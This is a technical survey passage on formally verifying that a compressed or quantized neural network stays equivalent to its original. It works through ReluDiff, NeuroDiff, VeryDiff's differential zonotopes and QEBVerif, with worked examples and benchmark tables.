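Paulsen and colleagues apply the rule to a two-input example with rounded weights, where $x_1$ is in $[4, 6]$ and $x_2$ is in $[1, 5]$. The first hidden unit receives $1.9x_1 - 2.1x_2$ in the original network and $2x_1 - 2x_2$ in the replacement, a difference of $0.1x_1 + 0.1x_2$, which lies in $[0.5, 1.1]$. The second receives $1.1x_1 + x_2$ in the original and $x_1 + x_2$ in the replacement, a difference of $-0.1x_1$, which lies in $[-0.6, -0.4]$.

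The second unit is active throughout the region in both networks, so the ReLU leaves its difference unchanged. The first is unstable in both, with inputs in $[-2.9, 9.3]$ and $[-2, 10]$. Subtracting the two output ranges would give

$$[0, 10] - [0, 9.3] = [-9.3, 10].$$

But the replacement's input always exceeds the original's by between 0.5 and 1.1. A ReLU preserves the order of two numbers and never moves them further apart, so the replacement's output minus the original's lies in $[0, 1.1]$.

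Suppose the next layer multiplies this unit's output by 2.1 in the original and by 2 in the replacement. The rule bounds the difference between the two products by

$$2\,[0, 1.1] - 0.1\,[0, 9.3] = [-0.93, 2.2],$$

whereas subtracting the separate ranges gives $[-19.53, 20]$. For the whole network, the first differential pass bounds the output difference to $[-0.53, 6.81]$. Separate analysis gave $[-25.76, 22.93]$ and the joined network $[-21.36, 19.13]$, so the differential bound is between five and seven times narrower.

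### Nine cases for a pair of ReLUs

Each unit in a pair can be inactive, active or unstable in the region, so there are nine cases. Let $s$ and $s'$ be the ReLU inputs in the original and the replacement, with $s$ in $[l, u]$ and $s'$ in $[l', u']$, and let their difference $d = s' - s$ lie in $[p, q]$.

| Original | Replacement | Difference after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | $0$ |
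| inactive | active | $s'$ |
| inactive | unstable | $[0,\ u']$ |
| active | inactive | $-s$ |
| active | active | $d$ |
| active | unstable | $[\max(-u, p),\ \max(-l, q)]$ |
| unstable | inactive | $[-u,\ 0]$ |
| unstable | active | $[\min(l', p),\ \min(u', q)]$ |
| unstable | unstable | $[\max(-u, p),\ \min(u', q)]$, but the lower end is 0 if $p \ge 0$ and the upper end is 0 if $q \le 0$ |

When both neurons in a pair are stable, ReluDiff can keep their difference as an expression in the network's inputs. Otherwise, it may have to use numeric bounds.

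When the original neuron is active and its replacement is unstable, the original outputs $s$, so the difference between the outputs is $\text{ReLU}(s + d) - s$. If $s + d \ge 0$, this equals $d$, and $d \ge -s$. If $s + d < 0$, it equals $-s$, and $-s > d$. The difference is therefore $\max(-s, d)$ in both cases. This maximum never decreases when $-s$ or $d$ increases, so its lower bound is $\max(-u, p)$ and its upper bound is $\max(-l, q)$.

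For example, let $s$ lie in $[1, 3]$ and $d$ in $[-1.5, -0.5]$, so that $s'$ lies in $[-0.5, 2.5]$. The formula gives $[-1.5, -0.5]$ for the output difference. Subtracting the output ranges instead gives $[0, 2.5] - [1, 3] = [-3, 1.5]$, which is too wide to show which output is larger.

The upper bound in the last row of the table can be much tighter than the published algorithm's. When both units are unstable and $d$ can have either sign, ReluDiff uses $u'$ as the upper bound. Paulsen and colleagues note that $\min(u', q)$ is also valid, but they had not yet proved it when they submitted the paper. For the earlier pair $\text{ReLU}(2.1x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(2x)$ on $[-1, 1]$, the replacement minus the original lies in $[-0.1, 0]$. The published rule gives $[-0.1, 2]$, and the improved one gives $[-0.1, 0.1]$.

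### Choosing where to split

If the bound on the difference between the networks' outputs is too wide, ReluDiff first runs both networks on a fixed number of sample inputs to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it halves the range of one input and analyses the two halves separately. ReluVal picks the input that most affects the output of a single network, but an input can strongly affect both networks in nearly the same way, and splitting such an input does little to tighten the bound on the difference.

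ReluDiff therefore uses the difference between the two networks' gradients, which measures how fast their outputs diverge as an input changes. It computes the gradients backwards from the output, multiplying by the weights and recording an interval wherever an unstable unit makes the slope uncertain. It then scores each input by multiplying the width of its range by the upper end of its gradient difference and taking the absolute value.

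In an example from the paper, the first input has a range of width 1.5 and the second a range of width 1. The original network's gradient is 1.1 for the first input and lies in $[-0.5, 0]$ for the second, so ReluVal would score them 1.65 and 0.5 and split the first. ReluDiff uses the gradient difference, which is $-0.1$ for the first input and lies in $[-0.5, 1]$ for the second, so it scores them 0.15 and 1 and splits the second.

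### The first evaluation

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks: 45 from ACAS Xu, three MNIST digit classifiers and one that recognizes human activities from a phone's motion sensors. They made each replacement by truncating the 32-bit floating-point weights to 16 bits. ReluVal and DeepPoly analysed the joined networks, and every tool had 30 minutes per property. The table shows how many properties each tool proved.

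| Benchmark | Properties | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
| Digits, three pixels vary freely | 300 | 300 | 297 | 280 |
| Digits, all pixels vary, 300 hidden units | 100 | 100 | 47 | 34 |
| Digits, all pixels vary, 1,024 hidden units | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits, all pixels vary, 4,096 hidden units | 100 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Human activities, 500 hidden units | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
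| Total | 842 | 745 | 413 | 322 |

ReluDiff is faster than ReluVal because it needs fewer splits. On one ACAS Xu property, ReluDiff finished all 42 networks in about 47 seconds, while ReluVal needed more than six hours. ReluVal checked over 66 million subregions and ReluDiff about 66,000.

However, these are easy cases, because truncation to 16 bits typically changes a weight by less than 0.1%, far less than pruning or 8-bit quantization does. The tolerances were also moderate, at 0.05 for ACAS Xu scores that range from $-0.5$ to 0.5, and 1 for digit scores that typically lie between $-10$ and 10. Each proof covers only the score of the target class, so it does not establish ε-equivalence for the whole output vector.

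ReluDiff reached its limit in this test on the largest digit network, where it completed only 22 proofs even though each pixel could change by just 3 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Halving one input range at a time makes slow progress when all 784 inputs vary. Even there, ReluDiff's first pass produced difference bounds nearly a hundred times tighter than ReluVal's and about ten times tighter than DeepPoly's. Paulsen and colleagues designed the tool for control applications with few inputs, and they leave open whether splitting inputs always refines the bounds effectively in other applications.

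### Keeping more of the expression

When two paired units are both unstable, ReluDiff replaces their difference with a fixed interval, which discards information about how the difference depends on the input. *NeuroDiff* describes two remedies.

The first is a pair of sloping bounds. Write the difference after the ReLU as $z = \text{ReLU}(s + d) - \text{ReLU}(s)$. It always lies between 0 and $d$, whichever order those two come in. If $d$ ranges over $[-0.1, 0.1]$, it follows that

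$$0.5d - 0.05 \;\le\; z \;\le\; 0.5d + 0.05.$$

For $\text{ReLU}(2.1x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(2x)$, $d = -0.1x$, so $z$ lies within 0.05 of $-0.05x$. Over the whole region, this bound allows values from $-0.1$ to 0.1, which is no tighter than the improved ReluDiff rule. But at any one input the range is 0.1 wide instead of 0.2, and the bound is still an expression in $x$, so it can partly cancel other terms in later layers.

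The second remedy represents the difference between two unstable units with a new symbol. Suppose $z$ lies in $[0, 1.1]$ and later layers compute $3z - 2z$. If the verifier substitutes the interval before simplifying, it gets $[0, 3.3] - [0, 2.2] = [-2.2, 3.3]$. If it keeps $z$ as a symbol, the expression simplifies to $z$, and the range is $[0, 1.1]$. Each new symbol adds computing time, and adding one for every unstable unit can reduce the overall benefit, so NeuroDiff uses heuristics to decide where a symbol will help.

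On a two-input network with rounded weights, separate analysis bounds the output difference to $[-21.83, 21.12]$ and ReluDiff bounds it to $[-3.11, 2.56]$. Sloping bounds narrow this to $[-1.97, 1.42]$, and adding one symbol narrows it to $[-1.65, 1.18]$. *NeuroDiff* reports that its tool is up to 1,000 times faster and up to five times more accurate than ReluDiff on benchmarks drawn from 49 networks, and that it proves many of the same properties on much larger regions. The speed and accuracy figures are best cases, whereas the final interval in the small example is half as wide as ReluDiff's.

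### Zonotopes

Teuber and colleagues keep the idea of tracking differences in VeryDiff but represent the bounds as zonotopes. A zonotope describes a set of vectors by a centre $c$ and a matrix $G$:

$$\{\,c + Ge \mid \text{every } e_i \in [-1, 1]\,\}.$$

Each column of $G$, called a generator, is a direction in which the vector can move, and $e_i$ determines how far. The resulting set is a star set whose coefficients are constrained only by their range, so it is less precise than a general star set but takes much less computation. The largest value of a coordinate is its centre plus the sum of the absolute values of its generator entries, so finding it doesn't require a linear program.

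A layer's weights and biases change $c$ and $G$ exactly as they do for a star set. An unstable ReLU needs an approximation. If its input $s$ lies in $[l, u]$, its output lies between $\lambda s$ and $\lambda s - \lambda l$, where $\lambda = u/(u - l)$. VeryDiff uses the line halfway between these two limits and adds a generator that covers the error on either side.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, illustrate this with the network $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, where both inputs lie in $[0, 1]$. Write $x_1 = 0.5 + 0.5e_1$ and $x_2 = 0.5 + 0.5e_2$. The first ReLU's input is never negative, so the ReLU changes nothing. The second has the input $0.5e_1 - 0.5e_2$, which lies in $[-1, 1]$, so $\lambda = 0.5$ and its output becomes

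$$0.25 + 0.25e_1 - 0.25e_2 + 0.25e_3.$$

The last term is the new generator. Adding the first unit gives $1.25 + 0.75e_1 + 0.25e_2 + 0.25e_3$, which ranges over $[0, 2.5]$. The true range is $[0, 2]$. (The paper prints 0.5 in place of 0.25 for both the constant and the new generator, which is sound but looser than the rule above.)

Now compare this network with an exact copy of itself. Each half introduces its own error coefficient, $e_3$ and $e_3'$, and subtracting the two zonotopes leaves $0.25e_3 - 0.25e_3'$, with a range of $[-0.5, 0.5]$. VeryDiff avoids this error by carrying a third zonotope, the differential zonotope, which contains the difference between the two hidden vectors. It starts at zero because the inputs are equal. If $Z$ describes the original's hidden values and $D$ the difference, a layer changes $D$ into

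$$W'D + (W' - W)\,Z + (b' - b).$$

This is ReluDiff's rule in matrix form. VeryDiff subtracts in the opposite order, which swaps the roles of the two networks. If the two networks are identical, $D$ stays at zero.

For the ReLU step, VeryDiff uses the same nine cases. Six have a linear expression in terms of the zonotopes already computed. The other three, in which one unit is unstable and its partner is either active or also unstable, need a new generator for the error. When both units are unstable, the result is a pair of parallel sloping bounds like the one above.

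The zonotopes for the two networks' outputs and the zonotope $D$ for their difference share the coefficients that represent the input. Fixing those coefficients fixes the input, and VeryDiff's soundness theorem guarantees that each network's output then lies in its own zonotope and the difference lies in $D$. The tool can therefore combine its bounds on the two outputs with its bounds on their difference.

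### Pruned units, depth and completeness

VeryDiff requires both networks to have the same number of layers, but not the same widths. Like NeuroDiff, it replaces each pruned unit with a row of zero weights, so every surviving unit stays paired with its counterpart in the other network.

Two paired neurons can still differ widely when one has a zero row of weights. If the deleted unit's output ranged from 0 to 3, the difference for its pair ranges from $-3$ to 0. This error is as large as the deleted unit's output and passes into the next layer, so pruning adds little to the bound when the unit is nearly always inactive. Teuber and colleagues acknowledge more generally that larger weight differences and accumulated ReLU errors may reduce the speedup.

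If the bounds fail to prove a property, VeryDiff splits the region by halving the range of one input, never by the state of a neuron. Teuber and colleagues therefore do not guarantee completeness. As the earlier example of a diagonal boundary showed, splitting inputs usually cannot remove all the error, so a property that holds by a very small margin may stay unproved however long the tool runs. This is less of a problem for properties with larger margins, and in the experiments VeryDiff proved more properties than the complete solvers.

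### What VeryDiff proved

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with other tools on networks pruned after training, some of which were also trained further. This is a harder test than truncation to 16 bits. Three rows of the table compare VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, and two compare it with NeuroDiff. The NeuroDiff rows are separate because NeuroDiff's implementation checks a somewhat different property, so VeryDiff had to prove that property too. The median speedup is calculated only over queries that both tools solved.

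| Networks | Property | Rival | Proofs: VeryDiff, rival | Counterexamples: VeryDiff, rival | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | ε-equivalence | α,β-CROWN | 150, 121 | 153, 150 | 15.4 |
| MNIST | ε-equivalence | α,β-CROWN | 352, 175 | 62, 110 | 516.9 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuroDiff's version | NeuroDiff | 169, 121 | 161, 79 | 43.1 |
| MNIST | NeuroDiff's version | NeuroDiff | 457, 410 | 242, 48 | 4.5 |
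| Particle jets | δ-Top-1 equivalence | α,β-CROWN | 77, 18 | not reported | 324.5 |

VeryDiff is weaker at finding counterexamples. It matched α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu, but on MNIST it found 62 counterexamples while α,β-CROWN found 110. Teuber and colleagues suspect this is because α,β-CROWN includes adversarial attacks, which search directly for inputs that break a property. It would make sense to run such an attack first and use VeryDiff only if the attack fails.

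The speedup of 516.9 may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time on MNIST refining the bounds of individual neurons. The number of proofs is a better measure, but it also reflects several differences between the programs. The clearest evidence is that turning on VeryDiff's differential zonotope increased the number of ε-equivalence proofs on the MNIST benchmark by 1,430%. NeuroDiff completed 410 proofs to VeryDiff's 457, which suggests that, for image classifiers, most of the gain comes from tracking differences at all and less from the choice of zonotopes.

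On the particle-jet networks, VeryDiff's guarantees were stronger than its lead in the number of proofs suggests. α,β-CROWN gave a guarantee for only ten networks, and for each of these VeryDiff proved equivalence down to the same confidence threshold or a lower one. The two tools tied on three networks, all at a threshold of $1 - 10^{-7}$. That threshold corresponds to a logit gap of about 16, so the proofs for those three networks cover very few inputs.

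This comparison dates from 2024, and VeryDiff's lead may be smaller now because α,β-CROWN has changed since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a new component of α,β-CROWN called Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of the search region and tightens the bounds on intermediate layers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) records that the developers also entered the tool in the following year's contest.

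### Why plain Top-1 equivalence gains nothing

Teuber and colleagues expected tight difference bounds to help with Top-1 equivalence as well. Instead, computing them slowed verification down. A little algebra explains why. Let $g$ be the amount by which class $k$ beats class $j$ in the original, and $g'$ the same gap in the replacement. If the difference bounds show that the gap can shrink by at most $\eta$, then

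$$g' \ge g - \eta.$$

Plain Top-1 equivalence must hold wherever $g \ge 0$, so this inequality guarantees only $g' \ge -\eta$. Even with $\eta = 0.001$, the predicted class could change. δ-Top-1 equivalence with a threshold of 0.9 requires agreement only where $g \ge 2.197$. With $\eta = 0.5$, the replacement's gap is then at least 1.697, so it still predicts class $k$. ε-equivalence is itself a bound on the difference, so any tightening of the computed bound directly helps to prove it.

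To check that both networks predict the same class, VeryDiff solves a linear program for each ordered pair of classes $(k, j)$. It maximizes the replacement's score for $j$ minus its score for $k$, under the condition that $k$ beats every other class in the original by at least $t$. A further constraint links the two networks' outputs to the differential zonotope. If no maximum exceeds zero, equivalence is proved for that region. Plain Top-1 equivalence uses $t = 0$, and δ-Top-1 equivalence uses the logit gap for the chosen threshold. Ten classes require up to 90 linear programs for each subregion.

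Teuber and colleagues regard the failure as a fundamental limitation of differential verification, whatever kind of bounds a tool uses. Their argument is convincing for regions that touch the original network's decision boundary. Where the original's margin stays well above zero, a difference bound can establish the replacement's class, as shown earlier. But ordinary bounds on the replacement's outputs will often establish it there too, which would explain why the extra work did not help in the tests.

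The differential zonotope made VeryDiff up to 677 times faster at verifying δ-Top-1 equivalence on the particle-jet networks at a threshold of 0.99. The speedup shrinks as the threshold approaches 1, because the condition on the original network's confidence then excludes most inputs by itself.

### Other uses of the same bounds

Newer work applies these bounds to other kinds of pairs. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to networks that have to run on encrypted data. The replacement there uses polynomials in place of the original activation functions. Let $\sigma$ be an original activation function and $p$ its polynomial, with inputs $y$ and $x$ in the two networks. The difference after the activation splits into two parts:

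$$p(x) - \sigma(y) = \bigl(p(x) - \sigma(x)\bigr) + \bigl(\sigma(x) - \sigma(y)\bigr).$$

The first part is at most the polynomial's approximation error. The second depends on how far apart the inputs are and how steep $\sigma$ can be. Differential verification suits this kind of replacement well because each unit has an obvious partner.

Athavale and colleagues use differential zonotopes to compare a network with itself on two nearby inputs. Their tool, TwoSafe, proves a form of global robustness. In the stricter version, if the network classifies an input with confidence above $\tau$, every input within a stated distance must receive the same class. The weaker, symmetric version requires the same class only if the network's confidence exceeds $\tau$ on both inputs. If $\tau$ is 80%, for example, the weaker version allows a small change in the input to switch the network's answer from dog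 with 95% confidence to cat with 60% confidence, since a user who rejects answers below 80% would reject the second one anyway.

The difference can no longer start at zero, and the obvious ways of encoding this fail. If both inputs use exactly the same generators, subtracting them gives zero, and the analysis wrongly skips all pairs of different inputs. If they use entirely separate generators, the two inputs can be at opposite ends of the region, and the bounds become useless. Athavale and colleagues give the inputs one large shared generator and one small private generator each. For a range of $[0, 1]$ and a maximum distance of 0.1, the encoding is

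$$x = 0.5 + 0.45e_1 + 0.05e_2, \qquad y = 0.5 + 0.45e_1 + 0.05e_3.$$

The difference is $0.05e_2 - 0.05e_3$, which is at most 0.1 in absolute value. Athavale and colleagues give a machine-checked proof that this encoding contains exactly the right pairs. They also split generators rather than input ranges, since two nearby inputs could otherwise fall on opposite sides of a cut and the check would miss the pair.

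The previous verifier for this property handled networks of up to 15 ReLUs, while TwoSafe handled 300 on ACAS Xu and 500 on an activity-recognition network with 561 inputs. For the stricter version at a distance of 0.001, an ACAS Xu proof took 182 seconds at $\tau = 0.99$ and 6,742 seconds at $\tau = 0.7$, and the tool timed out after two hours at $\tau = 0.6$. The activity network, which was trained with a penalty on large weights that tends to make verification easier, took under three seconds at every threshold from 0.6 to 0.99. At a distance of 0.01, verification of the stricter version succeeded only at $\tau = 0.99$.

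These results are not about compression, but the encoding would presumably also work for two different networks whose inputs differ slightly, for example if the device running the replacement network rounds its sensor readings.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) also compares several runs of one network. It treats each difference between corresponding neurons as an additional node, a "relational neuron", and propagates bounds on it through the layers. Branch and bound divides a problem into cases and discards those already settled. In a case where both neurons are inactive, their output difference is zero, however far apart their inputs are. A tool that compares two networks by splitting on neuron states might prove some of the properties that VeryDiff cannot prove by splitting inputs.

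### Difference bounds as a simulation relation

A successful run of differential verification produces more than a bound on the outputs. Suppose that after layer $k$ the verifier has a box $I_k$ containing the original's hidden vectors, a box $I'_k$ containing the replacement's, and a box $D_k$ containing their differences. Define

$$R_k = \{(h, h') \mid h \in I_k,\ \ h' \in I'_k,\ \ h' - h \in D_k\}.$$

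These relations meet the three conditions for a simulation proof of ε-equivalence.

- **Start:** both networks receive the same input $x$ from $X$. The boxes $I_0$ and $I'_0$ contain $X$, and $D_0$ contains only zero, so $(x, x)$ is in $R_0$.
- **Step:** take any pair in $R_{k-1}$. The rule for weights and the nine ReLU cases hold for all values within the bounds, including values that no input produces. The next pair of hidden vectors is therefore in $R_k$.
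- **Output:** the verifier has checked that every vector in $D_L$ has a norm of at most $\varepsilon$.

In the two-input example, $R_1$ requires the replacement's first hidden unit to be 0 to 1.1 above the original's, and its second to be 0.4 to 0.6 below the original's. The relation is approximate, meaning paired units must be close but need not be equal.

Zonotopes give a tighter relation of the same kind. A pair $(h, h')$ belongs to $R_k$ if a single choice of coefficients in the three zonotopes produces $h$, $h'$ and their difference. Teuber and colleagues prove the step condition in their soundness lemmas for weights and for ReLUs. For δ-Top-1 equivalence, only the output condition changes. If the original's scores have the required gap, the replacement must score the same class highest.

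The argument still holds if the input region is split. Each subregion has its own sequence of relations, and $R_k$ becomes the union of their $k$-th relations. Every input lies in at least one subregion, its hidden vectors stay within that subregion's relations, and the output condition holds in every subregion.

For pruned and quantized networks, a verifier can find a simulation proof automatically, without anyone inventing the relation. Engineers can also use the sizes of the boxes $D_k$ to find the layer where the bounds start to widen. A valid relation can still be very loose. If $D_k$ is wider than the activations themselves, the relation puts almost no limit on how far apart paired units are, but the proof may still succeed because later layers give those units small weights or ignore them. Swapping two hidden units of the replacement along with all their weights leaves its outputs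 unchanged, but can widen $D_k$ this much because each unit then has the wrong partner.

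## Quantized networks and integer arithmetic

Some quantized networks have rounded weights but still compute in floating point. If we ignore floating-point error, such a network is an ordinary ReLU network with slightly different weights, so all the methods described so far apply, as in ReluDiff's experiment with 16-bit weights. Other quantized networks also store activations as integers, which means rounding every hidden value. Such a network computes a step function, so its output stays constant while a hidden value changes slightly and then jumps. The difference rules for pairs of ReLUs do not cover this case because the quantized network is no longer a ReLU network.

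### Scale, rounding and clipping

To store a real number $v$ in $b$ bits, a quantizer divides it by a scale $s$, rounds to the nearest integer and clips the result to the range that $b$ bits can hold:

$$q = \text{clip}\bigl(\text{round}(v/s),\ -2^{b-1},\ 2^{b-1}-1\bigr), \qquad \tilde v = s\,q.$$

The device stores the integer $q$, which represents the number $\tilde v$. The scale $s$ is the step between neighbouring values of $\tilde v$. Rounding changes $v$ by at most $s/2$, but clipping can change it by any amount. With 4 bits and a step of 1/8, the available values run from $-1$ to 0.875, so a weight of 1.3 is clipped to 0.875.

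In fixed-point arithmetic, the scale is a power of two, $s = 2^{-F}$, where $F$ is the number of fractional bits. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) defines such an arithmetic by its set of numbers, a rounding mode and an overflow mode, which determines what happens to values outside the range. Overflow modes include clipping and wrapping. With wrapping, adding 1 to 127, the largest signed 8-bit integer, gives $-128$. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) notes that quantization research often assumes clipping, and that networks running on wrapping arithmetic need analysis beyond the usual error models.

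Engineers can choose a scale for the weights that avoids clipping, because they know all the weights. For activations, they usually estimate the range from sample inputs. If another input produces activations outside that range, the quantized network clips them, so a proof has to account for clipping even if it never occurred in testing.

### The error in one neuron

Rounding a neuron's weights to multiples of 1/8 changes a weight of 0.37 to 0.375. If we know only the step size, each weight could be off by up to 1/16. With 50 inputs, each between 0 and 1, the errors in the weighted sum could add up to $50/16 = 3.125$.

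But a verifier has both sets of weights, so it can compute each rounding error exactly. If all 50 weights were 0.37, each would be off by 0.005, and the sum could be off by at most 0.25. If the weights vary, some errors are positive and some negative, so the sum can be too high by at most the total of the positive errors and too low by at most the total of the negative ones. If the errors are spread evenly between $-1/16$ and $1/16$, each total is about 0.78, a quarter of the worst case.

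Rounding the activations adds an error that depends on the input, so the verifier cannot compute it in advance. Suppose the previous layer has also rounded the 50 inputs to multiples of 1/8, so that each may be off by up to 1/16 in either direction. With every weight at 0.375, this can change the sum by up to $50 \times 0.375/16 \approx 1.17$, more than four times the effect of rounding the weights. The neuron then rounds its own output, which can add an error of up to another 1/16.

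Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, give a small example of the difference this makes:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(1.2x_1 - 0.2x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(-0.7x_1 + 0.8x_2), \quad y = 0.3h_1 + 0.7h_2.$$

The inputs are 4-bit integers, which the original network divides by 15 and the quantized network divides by 16. The quantized network's weights and hidden values are multiples of 1/4. On the input $(9, 6)$, the original network has $h_1 = 0.64$ and $h_2 = 0$, so $y = 0.192$. For $h_1$, the quantized network computes $1.25 \times 9/16 - 0.25 \times 6/16 \approx 0.609$, which rounds to 0.5, and it outputs $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$. The error is 0.067, which is also the largest error that Zhang and colleagues report for inputs within 1 of $(9, 6)$. If only the weights are quantized and the hidden values are not rounded, the largest error is 0.044.

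### QEBVerif's two stages

QEBVerif tries to prove a bound on the difference between the outputs of a real-valued network and its integer version. Its first stage, differential reachability analysis, extends ReluDiff. At each hidden layer, it widens the interval for the difference between paired neurons by half a quantization step on each side to allow for rounding. The quantized network's activation clips values to between 0 and the largest storable value, and the lower limit replaces the ReLU. A neuron's range can lie below, between or above these limits, or cross one or both of them, which gives six cases. Combined with the three cases for the original network's ReLU, this makes 18, compared with nine when both networks use ordinary ReLUs.

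In the small example, consider all inputs within 3 of $(9, 6)$. The allowance for rounding widens the interval for the difference in $h_1$ before the activation from 0.078 to 0.328. The analysis then bounds the output error between $-0.245$ and 0.118, whereas checking all 49 inputs gives a true range of about $-0.152$ to 0.002. The first stage can therefore prove an error bound of 0.25 but not one of 0.2, although both are true.

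When the first stage fails, QEBVerif encodes both networks as a mixed-integer linear program and uses a solver to search for an input on which the error reaches the bound. Such a program can express rounding with an integer variable $z$ that satisfies $a - 0.5 \le z \le a + 0.5$. This makes $z$ the rounded value of $a$, except that $z$ can be either neighbour when $a$ lies halfway between two integers. Zhang and colleagues describe the combined method as sound and complete. Like ReluDiff, QEBVerif checks the score of only one class. It uses the class that the original network predicts at the centre of the region.

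Zhang and colleagues tested 4-, 6-, 8- and 10-bit quantization of an ACAS Xu network and five digit classifiers. The networks have 100 to 4,096 hidden units, or 310 to 4,890 neurons counting inputs and outputs. The table shows how many properties the first stage proved when it kept its bounds as linear expressions in the inputs.

| Network | Properties | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
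| ACAS Xu, inputs within 3/256 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 24 |
| ACAS Xu, inputs within 13/256 | 25 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Digits, 1 layer of 100 | 150 | 88 | 130 | 136 |
| Digits, 3 layers of 100 | 150 | 1 | 70 | 86 |
| Digits, 2 layers of 512 | 150 | 35 | 102 | 128 |
| Digits, 4 layers of 1,024 | 150 | 1 | 22 | 27 |

Proofs get harder with fewer bits and more layers, since each layer adds rounding error. Some of the unproved properties may be false. At 4 bits on ACAS Xu, though, the linear expressions were clearly the cause, because subtracting separately computed output ranges proved 15 of the 25 properties in the first row. For the digits, each pixel could change by 3 steps out of 255, and the error bounds ranged from 1 to 8. The looser bounds are weak evidence that decisions stay the same.

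The full method ran on everything except the largest digit network and the two largest ACAS Xu regions, with a limit of one hour per property. The first stage alone settled 60.19% of the 2,700 properties, and adding the mixed-integer program raised this to 85.67%. Adding difference intervals for the hidden neurons as constraints raised it to 88.59%, or 79 more properties. The program is exact without these constraints, and it settled most of the properties the first stage left open without any information about which hidden neurons correspond.

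### Choosing bit widths by equivalence checking

Engineers can also use a verifier while they are still deciding how far to compress. Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, choose a bit width for each layer by alternating between two tasks:

1. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions, looks for the smallest total number of bits at which the quantized network picks the same class as the original on a finite set of inputs.
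2. A verifier checks Top-1 equivalence on whole regions. If it finds a counterexample, that input joins the finite set and the search starts again.

The process ends when the verifier finds no counterexample, or fails if even the largest allowed bit widths do not pass. Each candidate needs its own check because more bits do not always mean less error. For example, suppose a layer's largest weight is 1 and another is 2/3. Under the scaling rule in *CEG4N*, 2 bits give a step of 2/3, which represents the second weight exactly, while 3 bits give a step of 2/7, which rounds it to about 0.571.

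All five ACAS Xu networks passed at 5 to 14 bits per layer. Two small digit classifiers passed at 3 or 4 bits per layer when only a few pixels could vary, but the verifier timed out when all 784 could vary. Every successful run took one iteration because the verifier accepted the first candidate, so the experiments do not show that counterexamples improve a design.

The proofs also covered little of the input space. Matos and colleagues verified regions around one sample input per class. A small classifier of iris flowers passed this check, yet its accuracy fell from 93.33% to 83.33%, and one digit classifier's accuracy fell from 91.98% to 86.7%. The proofs can still be valid, because the decisions changed outside the verified regions.

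Matos, de Lima Filho and colleagues extended the method in *Counterexample Guided Neural Network Quantization Refinement* (2023). They added a second verifier, based on star sets, and tested the method on more ACAS Xu networks, deeper digit classifiers and convolutional networks for colour images. They report up to 163% better accuracy than existing quantization techniques. Both versions quantize only the weights and biases, which the device converts back to floating point before computing, so they save memory but do not use integer arithmetic.

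### Newer bounds and larger models

Recent work on integer networks has mostly sought faster bounds. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, enclose rounding and clipping in one sloping band, so each neuron needs one new error term instead of two. They run a zonotope through each network separately and subtract the results. A slower version adds linear constraints to tighten the result. They compared both versions with the first stage of QEBVerif on ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits. The table gives the average width of the output error interval.

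| Largest input change | Zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/256 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6/256 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13/256 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 26/256 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Plain zonotopes took a few milliseconds at most, and the other two methods took between about 0.1 and 0.7 seconds. The constrained version is much tighter on small regions, but ACAS Xu scores typically lie between $-0.5$ and 0.5, so even an average width of 1.4 is more than the scores usually vary. At a radius of 19/256, both zonotope bounds changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits. A bound on quantization error should shrink as quantization gets finer, so these bounds apparently reflect how much each network's output can vary over the region, as one would expect from subtracting two separate analyses.

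Among these studies, the largest integer network with a proof over a whole input region is still QEBVerif's digit classifier, which has 4,096 hidden units. Guarantees for language models cover much larger networks but are weaker. GPTQ, also called OPTQ, is a popular method that rounds a layer's weights one after another and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) proves a worst-case bound on the resulting error in one layer's outputs on the calibration inputs used during quantization, provided that no weight is clipped. If the errors are spread evenly over their possible range, the average squared error is a third of the worst case. *Provable Post-Training Quantization* (2025) analyses OPTQ and a related method, Qronos, but leaves open when bounds on calibration data also limit the error on new inputs. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization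 Error Help?* (2026) gives layer-wise guarantees on the mean squared error, with many of the proofs checked by machine, but a small mean still allows large errors on particular inputs.

Another option is to compute the bound while the model runs. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (2026) does this for attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from earlier words. For each new piece of text, the program bounds the error from storing that information at low precision, and switches to the unquantized computation if the bound is too large. This avoids covering a region in advance, but it gives no assurance about an input before it arrives, and the bound covers only the attention operation.

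### The arithmetic that the device runs

A proof over real numbers may not hold for the program on the device, because floating-point results depend on the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$, which evaluates to 0 in double precision with rounding down, but to 1 if the subtraction is done first. The paper argues that soundness only for the ideal real-valued model is the wrong goal for a verifier. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that current verifiers produce. ReluDiff's outward rounding accounts for error in the verifier's own calculations but not for error on the device, so it does not solve this problem.

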